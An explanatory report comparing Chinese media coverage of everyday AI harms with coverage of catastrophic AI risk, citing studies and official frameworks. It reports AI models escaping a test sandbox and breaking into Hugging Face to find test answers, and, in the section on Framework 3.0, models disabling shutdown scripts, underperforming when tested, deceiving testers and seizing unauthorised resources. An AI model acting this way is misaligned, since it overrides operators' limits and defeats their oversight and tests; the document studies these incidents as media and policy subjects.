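# Why Chinese media cover AI fraud, rumours and job loss more than catastrophic AI risk

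## What is being compared, and how do Chinese media work?

Chinese news media often report on the dangers of AI. Much of this coverage is about criminals who fake faces on video calls, rumours written with chatbots, and jobs that AI may replace. Less of it is about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control, although Chinese leaders and state outlets spoke openly about loss of control in 2026. Possible explanations include censorship, the state's hopes for AI and the ordinary economics of news. It is unclear whether the everyday stories draw attention away from catastrophic risk or are simply more common than stories about it.

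Two news items from the summer of 2026 show the contrast. In June, the state news agency Xinhua 新华社 described a face-swap ring that police had broken up in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, in *新华调查丨揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026). The suspects bought names, identity numbers and ID photos on a foreign chat app for 5 to 10 yuan a set. They used foreign AI tools to sharpen the photos and animate them, so that the people in them appeared to blink and shake their heads. When a social media platform asked a new user to show a live face, a "virtual camera" program fed it the finished clip instead of the phone's camera feed. The gang sold the resulting real-name accounts to buyers who used them to advertise gambling and pornography sites. Police arrested 14 people and seized more than 50,000 fake videos.

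The reporters present the problem as the theft of faces. They trace it to young suspects with little schooling and no job, insiders who sell data, and foreign hackers and websites, and they say cheap AI tools make the crime easier. The people they interview want tougher policing, better detection software, stricter duties for platforms and lessons for schoolchildren. Nobody in the article proposes that companies build AI more slowly.

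A month later another Xinhua reporter, Wu Xiaoling 吴晓凌 (2026), wrote in *OpenAI承认其模型测试失控 侵入抱抱脸系统* that two models from the US company OpenAI had "lost control" during an internal test. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where they could only install software packages through a single program. The models found an unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold solutions to the test, and they broke in. The story has no criminal, and Wu blames hardly anyone. In Wu's account, the problem is that the models' skill exceeded the controls on them, and the remedy, taken from OpenAI, is stronger test environments and safeguards. Wu also reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu after commercial American models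 had blocked its requests, a detail that flatters Chinese industry.

Communication scholars call this kind of selection framing. Robert Entman defines it as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them prominent to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those responsible and what to do (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*).

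Later articles on the Hugging Face break-in framed the same event in different ways, and a researcher who sorted them by topic alone would miss most of these differences. Shang Xuqian 尚绪谦 (2026), in *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, relayed the view of a United Nations scientific panel that harm can follow when an AI system's goals differ from its user's intentions, and that aviation and nuclear energy offer models for managing the risk. On the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Zhong Yan 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, criticised the United States for letting the market lead, and called for faster governance alongside continued development. A blogger on the portal ifeng, Keji Xiaomogu 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *谈到人工智能，为什么“失控”才是目标？*, accused the AI companies of making reckless decisions and then marketing the result as proof of their products' power. The blogger wanted compulsory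 safety reviews before release, like those for new drugs.

### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Everyday harm means damage that AI already does in ordinary life, such as fraud, rumours, violations of privacy and job loss. In an early example, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, handled the case of a man who transferred 4.3 million yuan after a video chat with someone impersonating a friend (China Daily, *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'*, 2023). Catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

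Mass unemployment does not fit either definition well. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator has suffered an everyday harm. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in 2025, warns of a steep fall in demand for traditional labour as labour loses value in production. That would transform society without necessarily killing anyone or ending human control. It therefore makes sense to class stories about unemployment as everyday harm unless the writer connects them to people losing control of AI.

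Cyberattacks are harder to classify. At a briefing covered by CCTV.com 央视网's *开局起步“十五五”｜公安机关采取多种措施打击整治“利用新技术实施犯罪* (2026), a senior police official listed AI-assisted break-ins at government and company systems alongside fraud and rumour-making as forms of one new kind of crime. The Hugging Face break-in, which nobody ordered, was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, but it was far from a catastrophe. CCTV News 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) shows how a journalist can connect such an incident to either large-scale or everyday harm. One scholar in the report imagined an agent disrupting a city's traffic lights, while another warned that agents might access files on people's own phones and computers. A careful researcher would put these incidents in a separate category and check whether counting them as everyday harms or as catastrophic risks changes the result.

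### Anquan and shikong

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". "AI anquan" can therefore mean preventing accidents, repelling attackers or keeping politically harmful text out of a chatbot's answers. Zhong's commentary uses the word for a cybersecurity test, for the safety of what an AI system does and for national security. For language models, the word long referred mainly to content safety, according to a security researcher interviewed by Hu Hanyan 胡含嫣 and Qin Sheng 秦盛 (2026) in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*. Their article describes the worry as shifting from AI saying the wrong thing to AI doing the wrong thing. Official documents combine all these senses. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 framework covers nearly thirty risks, from information content to weapons knowledge and loss of control.

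A search for "AI anquan" returns articles on content rules and data leaks, as well as any on extinction. A researcher who counted every result as evidence of concern about catastrophe would greatly overstate that concern.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", poses a different problem because it describes events that vary widely in scale. Science and Technology Daily 科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), whose headline refers to frequent *shikong* incidents, opens with an OpenAI agent that got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. At the other extreme, ifeng Tech 凤凰网科技's *外媒：AI末日论甚嚣尘上，美科技巨头为何管不住AI？* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible" loss of control.

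Some Chinese writers try to distinguish these meanings. In *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (Yangcheng Evening News 羊城晚报, 2026), an expert explained that an AI system that launches an attack on its own is carrying out a task and has not become self-aware. Zheng Youde 郑友德 argued in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, that isolated breaches under test conditions do not prove that AI is fully out of control or justify halting all the relevant research. Zheng still thought the risk deserved serious assessment.

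Keyword searches can also miss relevant articles. Shang and CCTV News both used *yuejie* (越界), "crossing the line", in their headlines on the Hugging Face incident. A search of headlines for *shikong* would miss both, so someone has to read the articles to identify such coverage.

### Outlets, licences and censorship

*Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024) describes a dual press of official and commercial media that grew out of the market reforms of the late 1970s. Some scholars add a semi-official group in between. Official outlets, such as Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV, belong to the party or the state. Commercial outlets earn their income from the market but operate under state licence, and many have state shareholders. A lower tier consists of what Chinese speakers call self-media (*zimeiti*, 自媒体), which are accounts that individuals or small firms run on platforms such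 as WeChat, the messaging and social media app. Ji and colleagues treat WeChat as the most important channel through which Chinese people receive, discuss and share news.

The main regulator of this online activity is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Under its 2017 rules, anyone who publishes news online about politics, the economy or other public affairs needs a licence from the CAC or one of its local offices, and privately funded companies may not do original reporting in these areas. Sheehan and Singer call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and two organisations under it issued the 2025 framework. The CAC therefore oversees both AI services and most of what Chinese people read about them online.

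Because of these limits on reporting, portals and local sites rely heavily on reprints. The day after Xinhua published the Jiaozhou story, for example, Taiyuan News Net 太原新闻网 reprinted the text as *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026). A day later a Fuzhou site carried it as Xinhua's *数万条人脸信息，现身“网络黑市* (2026), under a new headline about face data on the black market that mentions neither AI nor fraud. In November, Litchi News 荔枝新闻's *8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑 AI伪造人脸注册交友账号20元起卖* (2026) reported that a Jiaozhou court had sentenced eight people, apparently from the same ring. The police figures appeared again in December in Hangzhou.com.cn 杭州网's *警惕远程操控手机、“AI换脸”诈骗！您需要的知识都在这儿了* (2026), a round-up of warnings from four central outlets.

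That makes five articles from what looks like one investigation, and a headline search for "AI face-swap" (AI换脸) would find three of them. Stories about loss of control are reprinted too. Xinhua's report on OpenAI reappeared on the portal Sina as Zhengshi'er 政事儿's *AI搞事情？* ("Is AI stirring up trouble?", 2026). Whether to count reprints depends on the research question, because they are part of what readers see but reveal little about how many separate events editors thought worth investigating.

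Censorship works at several points. Before publication, the party's Central Propaganda Department and its local branches, along with the CAC, send editors directives to use only Xinhua's version of a story, keep it off the front page, or not cover it. After publication, platforms delete content. Chinese law holds them responsible for what their users post, which gives them reason to remove more than they are told to. Reporters and editors also drop ideas themselves because the limits are vague and the penalties real, and this self-censorship leaves almost no trace for researchers to find.

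Ji and colleagues write that tighter media policy under Xi Jinping has made critical journalism harder, and that journalists who attempt it risk sanctions or must look for "side doors". One of the same researchers notes in Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* that Chinese media seldom follow regulatory moves and big lawsuits against technology companies closely before an official decision.

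Censors could suppress stories about AI catastrophe, as they could stories on other subjects, but none of this shows that they have. The subject is at least not forbidden outright, since Zhong's commentary on the *Qiushi* website included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will get completely out of control.

### Smaller share, suppression and crowding out

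Showing that Chinese media cover catastrophic AI risk less does not establish that they hide it or that fraud stories draw attention away from it. Those claims need different evidence.

Counting articles can show whether catastrophic AI risk gets a smaller share of coverage, once questions about terminology and reprints are settled. Suppression means that somebody stopped coverage that would otherwise have appeared, so showing it requires evidence such as a directive, a deleted article or an editor's testimony. Crowding out means that one subject receives less attention *because* another receives more. A low share is compatible with either, both or neither, since editors may simply have had little to report.

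Some made-up figures illustrate the difference. Suppose Chinese outlets publish 100 AI risk stories in one year, 5 of them about catastrophe, and 300 AI risk stories the next year.

| Invented case | All risk stories | Catastrophe stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second year, version A | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Second year, version B | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Second year, version C | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |

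In version A, the number of catastrophe stories triples and their share of coverage stays the same. Everyday harm dominates as heavily as before, but it has crowded nothing out. In version B, there are as many catastrophe stories as before, but their share has dropped by two thirds. It is less clear whether anything has been lost in this case, because that depends on how fixed the space is. A website can always add a page, but a half-hour bulletin can't run longer and a reader has only so much time in an evening.

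In Version C, catastrophe stories decrease in a year when other risk stories multiply. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but it would not be the only possible explanation. AI laboratories might have made less news that year, or officials might have told editors to avoid the topic. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to find a surge in fraud coverage that began for unrelated reasons, such as a police campaign, and check whether catastrophe stories declined during the surge and recovered afterwards.

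## Do everyday harms dominate Chinese coverage, and is China unusual?

Everyday harms probably make up most of Chinese media coverage of AI risks. That would not make China unusual, because these harms also lead by a wide margin in English-language news from 27 countries. Chinese newspapers seem to write about AI more hopefully than British and American ones. It is much less certain that they give catastrophic risk a smaller share of their risk coverage, because researchers designed the relevant studies for other purposes. None of them compares how often fraud, rumours, job loss and catastrophe appear in broad samples of Chinese-language and foreign news.

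### Newspapers in China and elsewhere

In *AI anxiety?* (2023), Wang, Downey and Yang compared AI coverage in nine newspapers from Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022. They used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to appear in the same articles and researchers interpret each group. For instance, a group containing "worker", "factory" and "replace" would suggest a topic about automation. They found both utopian and dystopian stories about AI, as scholars have found about earlier technologies. They concluded that debates about AI mostly reflect each country's own priorities, hopes and fears.

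This makes it plausible that Chinese papers cover different concerns from British ones, but it doesn't measure how often they cover each. A topic model mainly picks up an article's dominant vocabulary. If a long piece about a new chatbot quotes one scientist on human extinction, the model will probably group it with other pieces about chatbots, and the results won't show the warning. Nearly all of the sample also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the last weeks of 2022, and so predates the chatbots that people now use to write rumours. All of it predates the public warnings about extinction that leading AI scientists signed in 2023.

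*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025) studies coverage of generative AI in the same three countries and the United States. Its method builds on the work of Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who sorted stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One fear, obsolescence, is that machines will make people unnecessary, above all at work, which is close to job loss. Another, uprising, is that machines will turn on their makers, which is close to loss of control. Counting these two fears in each country's newspapers therefore compares everyday and catastrophic risk more directly than measuring general optimism does. The comparison is still imperfect, because none of the four fears is about criminals using AI to defraud people.

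The study found that the British and American newspapers ran more dystopian stories, emphasising job losses and misinformation. The Chinese and Indian papers were more utopian and stressed technological leadership, economic growth and social progress.

The British and American papers stood out here for covering job loss and misinformation. Both are everyday harms, so the result doesn't prove that Western papers talk about catastrophe while Chinese papers avoid it. If anything, it seems to conflict with the idea that Chinese media dwell on lost jobs and fabricated rumours. Both claims can be true, however, because a Chinese newspaper may run few stories about risk, most of them about fraud, among many about growth. Newspapers are also only part of what Chinese people read and watch, and a police warning about face-swapping may reach them through a broadcaster, a local portal or a WeChat account.

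Indian newspapers are mostly privately owned and receive no directives from a propaganda department, but like Chinese newspapers, they were more hopeful than the British and American press. Party control may still help explain the Chinese tone, but a press can evidently be upbeat without it.

### The international baseline

The most detailed figures to compare Chinese coverage against come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "deepfake", and kept articles from national news outlets whose text they could download. This gave them 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024.

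They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o pick out the articles that described effects of AI and list every harm in them. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o applied those categories to the rest. The table gives the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several.

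| Category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, fraud, fake news, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright, cybercrime | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, weapons instructions | 8.29% |
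| Existential | Human extinction, collapse of civilisation, loss of control | 7.24% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, pollution | 1.86% |

Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Societal risk was the most common category in all six regions compared. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and was least common in Africa. An outlet's politics made about as much difference as its region, with right-leaning outlets mentioning existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media prioritise harms people can already see over public figures' statements about superintelligence.

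These categories do not exactly match the division between everyday harm and catastrophic risk. "Societal" includes the fear that AI will build financial products too complex for anyone to control. "Content safety" includes chatbots that help people make biological weapons, which could kill on a catastrophic scale. Reclassifying these stories would not change the order, though. Even if every content safety article were about catastrophe, content safety and existential risk together would cover at most 15.5% of the articles, less than a third of the societal share.

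GPT-4o's mistakes cast more doubt on the exact figure. In the hand-checked sample, it found 95% of the existential risks, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If both error rates held across all the coverage, the true share would be somewhat under 6%. This correction is rough because the sample contained only 38 existential risks and the researchers tested the model on single harms, not whole articles. The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which is the definition of a different category. GPT-4o presumably relied on the category's name, since it found so many of the existential risks.

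The denominator also matters. Existential risk accounts for 7.24% of the articles that mention some harm, but about 2.8% of all the AI articles that the team downloaded. Comparing the 2.8% with the share of catastrophe in a collection of Chinese risk stories could make China appear more worried about extinction than the rest of the world, even if it is not.

Much also depends on labels, as a second paper by the same team shows. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published over the same months, using categories from a repository of AI risks kept at MIT. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. Like *anquan*, this English label is ambiguous. It covers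 the annihilation of humankind, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Treating it as a measure of catastrophic risk would give a figure nearly three times as high as the first paper's, from much the same news.

The second paper also shows that countries differ in which everyday harms their media cover most. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harms led with 37.3% of articles, ahead of deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, with 31.1%. The order was the same in South Africa. In India, misuse led with 34.5%, ahead of socioeconomic and environmental harms with 28.9%. Misuse also led in Britain, Australia and Israel, so Chinese outlets would not be unusual if they do write more about criminals than about lost jobs.

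### How much of the baseline is Chinese

The first of these two samples includes Chinese outlets, but they supplied only 549 of the 42,853 articles, or 1.3%, compared with 43% from the United States. The results for Asia can't stand in for China, because nearly half of the Asian articles came from India and only about one in twenty from China. Allaham and colleagues give no separate result for China, and a very reliable one would be hard to get from so few articles. If the Chinese articles mentioned harms as often as the others did, about 200 of them would have entered the analysis of risks and perhaps 15 would have mentioned existential risk, so a few misclassified articles could change the result.

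Those 549 articles also would not represent what people in China read. All are in English, and much of the English-language journalism in China is for foreigners. The list of countries has no separate entry for Hong Kong, so some of the articles may come from Hong Kong papers, which have a different history and readership. The team also dropped outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as questionable, which could have removed some state media.

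The researchers acknowledge that English-language outlets cannot represent the whole debate in countries with other main languages, and this limitation is severe for China. The study is good evidence that everyday harms dominate English-language news about AI risk in much of the world, but it provides almost no direct evidence about Chinese-language news.

### What Chinese people wrote about AI online

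Older research on Chinese social media helps a little, since it at least deals with Chinese texts. One project covered about 140,000 articles about AI published from 2015 to 2018 on WeChat and the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) summarises the result: social media largely followed the party-state media in stressing the economic benefits of AI, with little critical debate.

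Mao and Shi-Kupfer found something very different in their own study. They searched WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with students and technology workers, for posts about "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020. They read and coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers. Only 7.1% of the WeChat articles presented AI as generally beneficial, while 27.1% stressed its risks and most of the rest weighed both sides or passed no judgement. On Zhihu, 38.7% of the answers stressed the risks and 19.4% the benefits.

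The contrast with the earlier research probably comes from the search terms. Articles about "AI ethics" usually discuss a problem, while articles about "AI" in general may just announce a product. Researchers who describe the tone of Chinese coverage therefore need to specify which articles they studied.

On WeChat, where almost half the authors were researchers, the leading concerns were who is responsible when AI goes wrong (18.1%), privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%). Most examples of biased AI came from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting program that favoured men. Employment accounted for only 8%. The category "concerns for humanity" accounted for 10.3%, but it combined the fear that AI could threaten the human race with worries about isolation and the loss of human warmth, so the share for catastrophic risk alone must be lower.

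On Zhihu, by contrast, ordinary users wrote most of the answers, and they worried more about jobs and the future of humanity than about privacy or legal responsibility. They often cited *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and fear of AI overtaking humans was especially common before 2018. The paper gives a figure of 9.1% for concerns about humanity on Zhihu, but this is probably a misprint, because it also ranks employment second with 11.7%, and its conclusion describes concern for humanity as a particular emphasis of the site. Something close to catastrophic risk may therefore have been the leading worry on at least one popular Chinese platform several years before ChatGPT.

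Mao and Shi-Kupfer's study is better evidence of what some educated Chinese internet users found worrying than of what editors chose to publish. They left out purely factual news reports because they wanted opinions, so a plain police report about a face-swap fraud would not have counted, however many people read it. Their search terms also favoured philosophical discussion, and 65.3% of the Zhihu answers dealt with AI in general rather than a particular use of it.

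More recent work confirms that the type of author matters. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a microblogging platform, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts wrote mainly about complying with the rules, whereas ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and made particular use of satire. Sampling only official accounts would have missed this satire, and sampling only ordinary users would have made Chinese discussion look more unruly than the official news is.

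Research on Chinese journalists is scarcer. Ji and colleagues noted in 2024 that few scholars had examined how journalists in China depict AI. Their own study looked at 23 critical investigations of algorithms.

### A difference in tone or in the risks covered?

A country's media can give catastrophic AI risk little space either by covering other risks instead or by writing less about risk of any kind. Suppose British and Chinese outlets each publish 1,000 articles about AI, and 400 of the British articles mention a risk but only 200 of the Chinese ones do. If 7% of those risk articles in each country mention catastrophe, British outlets would publish 28 articles that mention it and Chinese outlets 14, even though it has the same share of risk coverage in both countries.

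The figures are invented, but the existing evidence fits this second possibility better than the first. Besides the four-country newspaper study, *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* found more positive news coverage in South and East Asia and more scepticism about regulation in Western media. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines worldwide, in which outlets in the Global North (the richer countries) framed AI negatively more often, in about 24% of headlines. Outlets in the Global South put more emphasis on innovation and less on ethics and privacy. Most headlines were neutral, so the two groups differ only in degree, and comparing such large groups of countries gives weak evidence about China in particular.

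Hopeful coverage of AI also appears outside Asia. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (2026) analysed 1,466 articles from six Chilean outlets. Before ChatGPT, these outlets recognised what AI could do but also raised concerns about lost jobs, governance and human identity. Afterwards they wrote mostly about useful applications, in positive terms, and came to resemble East Asian media in emphasising innovation and creativity. Chile is a democracy with no AI industry to rival America's. Its press may have become more positive for reasons unrelated to China's, but the change shows that this kind of coverage can arise without censorship or great-power rivalry.

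There is some evidence on the other side. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. If Chinese papers seldom made such comparisons in those years, their coverage would differ in the kind of danger it described as well as in tone. But the research included no Chinese papers and was not designed to measure what share of risk coverage was about catastrophe. Nuclear comparisons can also be mild. The Xinhua report on the United Nations panel mentioned nuclear energy as an industry that has learned to manage its risks.

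On balance, the evidence that Chinese coverage of AI is more positive in tone is stronger than the evidence that it distinctly favours everyday over catastrophic risks. Such a preference remains possible, but the case for it rests mostly on the impression that Chinese news leaves, and someone who read 16,312 English-language news articles would get much the same impression.

All of these findings are also becoming outdated quickly. The international baseline ends in October 2024 and Zhang's Weibo posts end in January 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in. In early 2026, the Chinese phrase for "AI anxiety" began to appear in podcasts, articles and videos after a craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent. According to StratNews Global's *China AI Anxiety Reflects the Perils of Breakneck Tech Growth* (2026), an index of WeChat searches for the phrase rose sharply from mid-February and passed 2 million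 on 10 March. The index measures searches rather than news coverage, and people can be anxious about falling behind at work without thinking about extinction. Still, Chinese coverage in 2026 may have been less cheerful than the coverage in the older studies.

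## What do Chinese officials and media already say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have warned publicly about losing control of AI since at least 2023. In July of that year, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects about a dozen statements by Chinese officials, institutions and scientists. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every respect), and MIRI picked statements that make China look ready to cooperate. But some of the strongest official language is in technical guidance that standards officials wrote mainly for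 Chinese companies and regulators.

### Three versions of the safety framework

This guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body under the CAC, first issued it in 2024 and has revised it every September since. The framework is advisory. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng 文禹衡 compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

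TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The framework's long list of risks began with technical flaws, such as bias and weak defences against attack. It then covered risks from the uses of AI, which the consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises as network, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Loss of control was the last of the ethical risks and the last entry in the whole list.

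Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, as Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. According to the Reuters report, it described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the AI began acquiring resources and copying itself. This is more worrying than a gradual change, which would give regulators time to notice and respond. Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary later published on the website of the CAC, the regulator that licenses online news, explained that this principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

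Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the passages on extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that these passages had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and AI that becomes uncontrollable. The drafters proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. But Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to continue to take priority.

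TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control. It also urges work on shared rules for AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), although the same paragraph calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

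Loss of control now appears in several parts of the risk list. The "secondary" risks, which concern AI's effects on society as a whole, still include the old scenario that AI might escape human control. A more concrete version has moved up to fourth on the list, after false output, unreliable safeguards and malicious prompts. It appears among the flaws in the models themselves and covers behaviour that departs from what people expect. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

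A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Still others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores, which matches the Hugging Face break-in, though the box doesn't name a company or country. The drafters don't blame criminals for any of this. Elsewhere in the list, they write that developers may have given a model too little safety training for it to absorb the rules.

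Loss of control is still only one of many concerns in the document, which also covers biased algorithms, leaked personal data and robots that injure people. TC260 even counts export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI safety risk, which shows how broad the term *anquan* can be.

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

The principle on loss of control in version 3.0 ends with a passage taken almost word for word from the speech Xi Jinping gave on 17 July 2026 to open the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua published an official English translation, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026).

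In his keynote speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi made four points, about innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he criticised countries that overstretch the concept of national security in AI. The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), uses the word *shikong* (loss of control) only once. It appears near the end, where Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) must be improved.

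MIRI introduces this passage by saying Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a reasonable inference, but Xi didn't describe such a scenario or mention extinction. He was just as general about everyday harm, with no mention of fraud, rumours or unemployment, so his brevity about loss of control doesn't show a particular reluctance to discuss catastrophe.

Editors could still choose which part of the speech to emphasise. Xi spent most of it on development and cooperation, but CCTV News's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), a short video item from the same day, put human control in its headline.

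A week later, the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* was running a series on four questions that Xi had posed, including how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. The third instalment, Wang Meihua 王美华's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), took up another, about how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. In a commentary on the page, Wang worried that students who hand in essays with obvious traces of AI may lose the ability to think for themselves. One instalment can't show how journalists usually treat such broad questions, but Wang's focus on schoolwork shows how easily an abstract risk can turn into an everyday one.

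### How news outlets presented the framework

The CAC's WeChat account, 网信中国, announced Framework 3.0 in a short notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which Xinhua's website republished. The notice promises to keep AI "safe and controllable" but similarly leaves out self-improvement, catastrophic risk and loss of control.

Three days later, CCTV News interviewed specialists from two institutes that helped draft the framework and from an industry association for *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). They discussed contaminated training data, back doors in open-source software, compliance tests and the division of work between government and companies, but none of them mentioned AI escaping human control.

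Other outlets paid more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On CCTV's *News 1+1* programme, Wen said that what agents do in virtual space could now affect the physical world. A China Daily opinion page was headlined *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Such risks are loss of control in the smaller sense of *shikong*, where a program does things its user didn't authorise.

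At the end of September, CCTV News connected the framework directly to the larger sense of losing control. Its report *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* covered debates at the United Nations about the Hugging Face break-in. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had told the Security Council that the risk of losing control was moving from theory to reality. The researcher Zeng Yi 曾毅 said the real risk of AI is that systems learn unacceptable methods from human data on the internet and may use them without intending to hurt anyone. He criticised companies that regulate themselves and the policies of the governments where the incidents took place.

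The reporter then cited Framework 3.0 as an example of how China is improving its governance. The measures described include mandatory human approval for important decisions and a unique identity for every agent, so that investigators can trace what it did. The report describes incidents involving an American company and details a Chinese regulatory response, but the reporter says near the start that every country has to answer the questions the break-in raised.

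### Superintelligence in the *People's Daily*

Zeng had already given a much more explicit warning in the *People's Daily*. On 9 January 2026, its opinion section published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligent AI"), a conversation between Zeng and the staff commentator Peng Fei 彭飞. The English-language state newspaper *China Daily* printed excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026).

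Zeng argues that people would struggle to understand or control a superintelligence. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference, with catastrophic consequences. Developers now try to teach AI human values partly by having people rate a model's answers and training the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Zeng expects this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail with superintelligence.

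His preferred solution is an AI that develops its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition. He calls this an ideal vision, and the excerpts don't explain how anyone would build it. More practically, he says developers should put safety first even if that weakens their models, countries should avoid an arms race, and it would be better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster.

Zeng also briefly compares everyday harm with catastrophic risk. He thinks developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models, and that the real long-term challenge is making superintelligence behave as humans expect. A newspaper that shared his priorities would not fill its AI risk coverage with fraud cases.

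Zeng has used the word "extinction" elsewhere, but it doesn't appear in the excerpts. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause "the extinction of humankind", and the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the *People's Daily*, published that speech in English. In a 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. The milder language of 2026 might reflect his own caution, editing by either newspaper, or a different audience.

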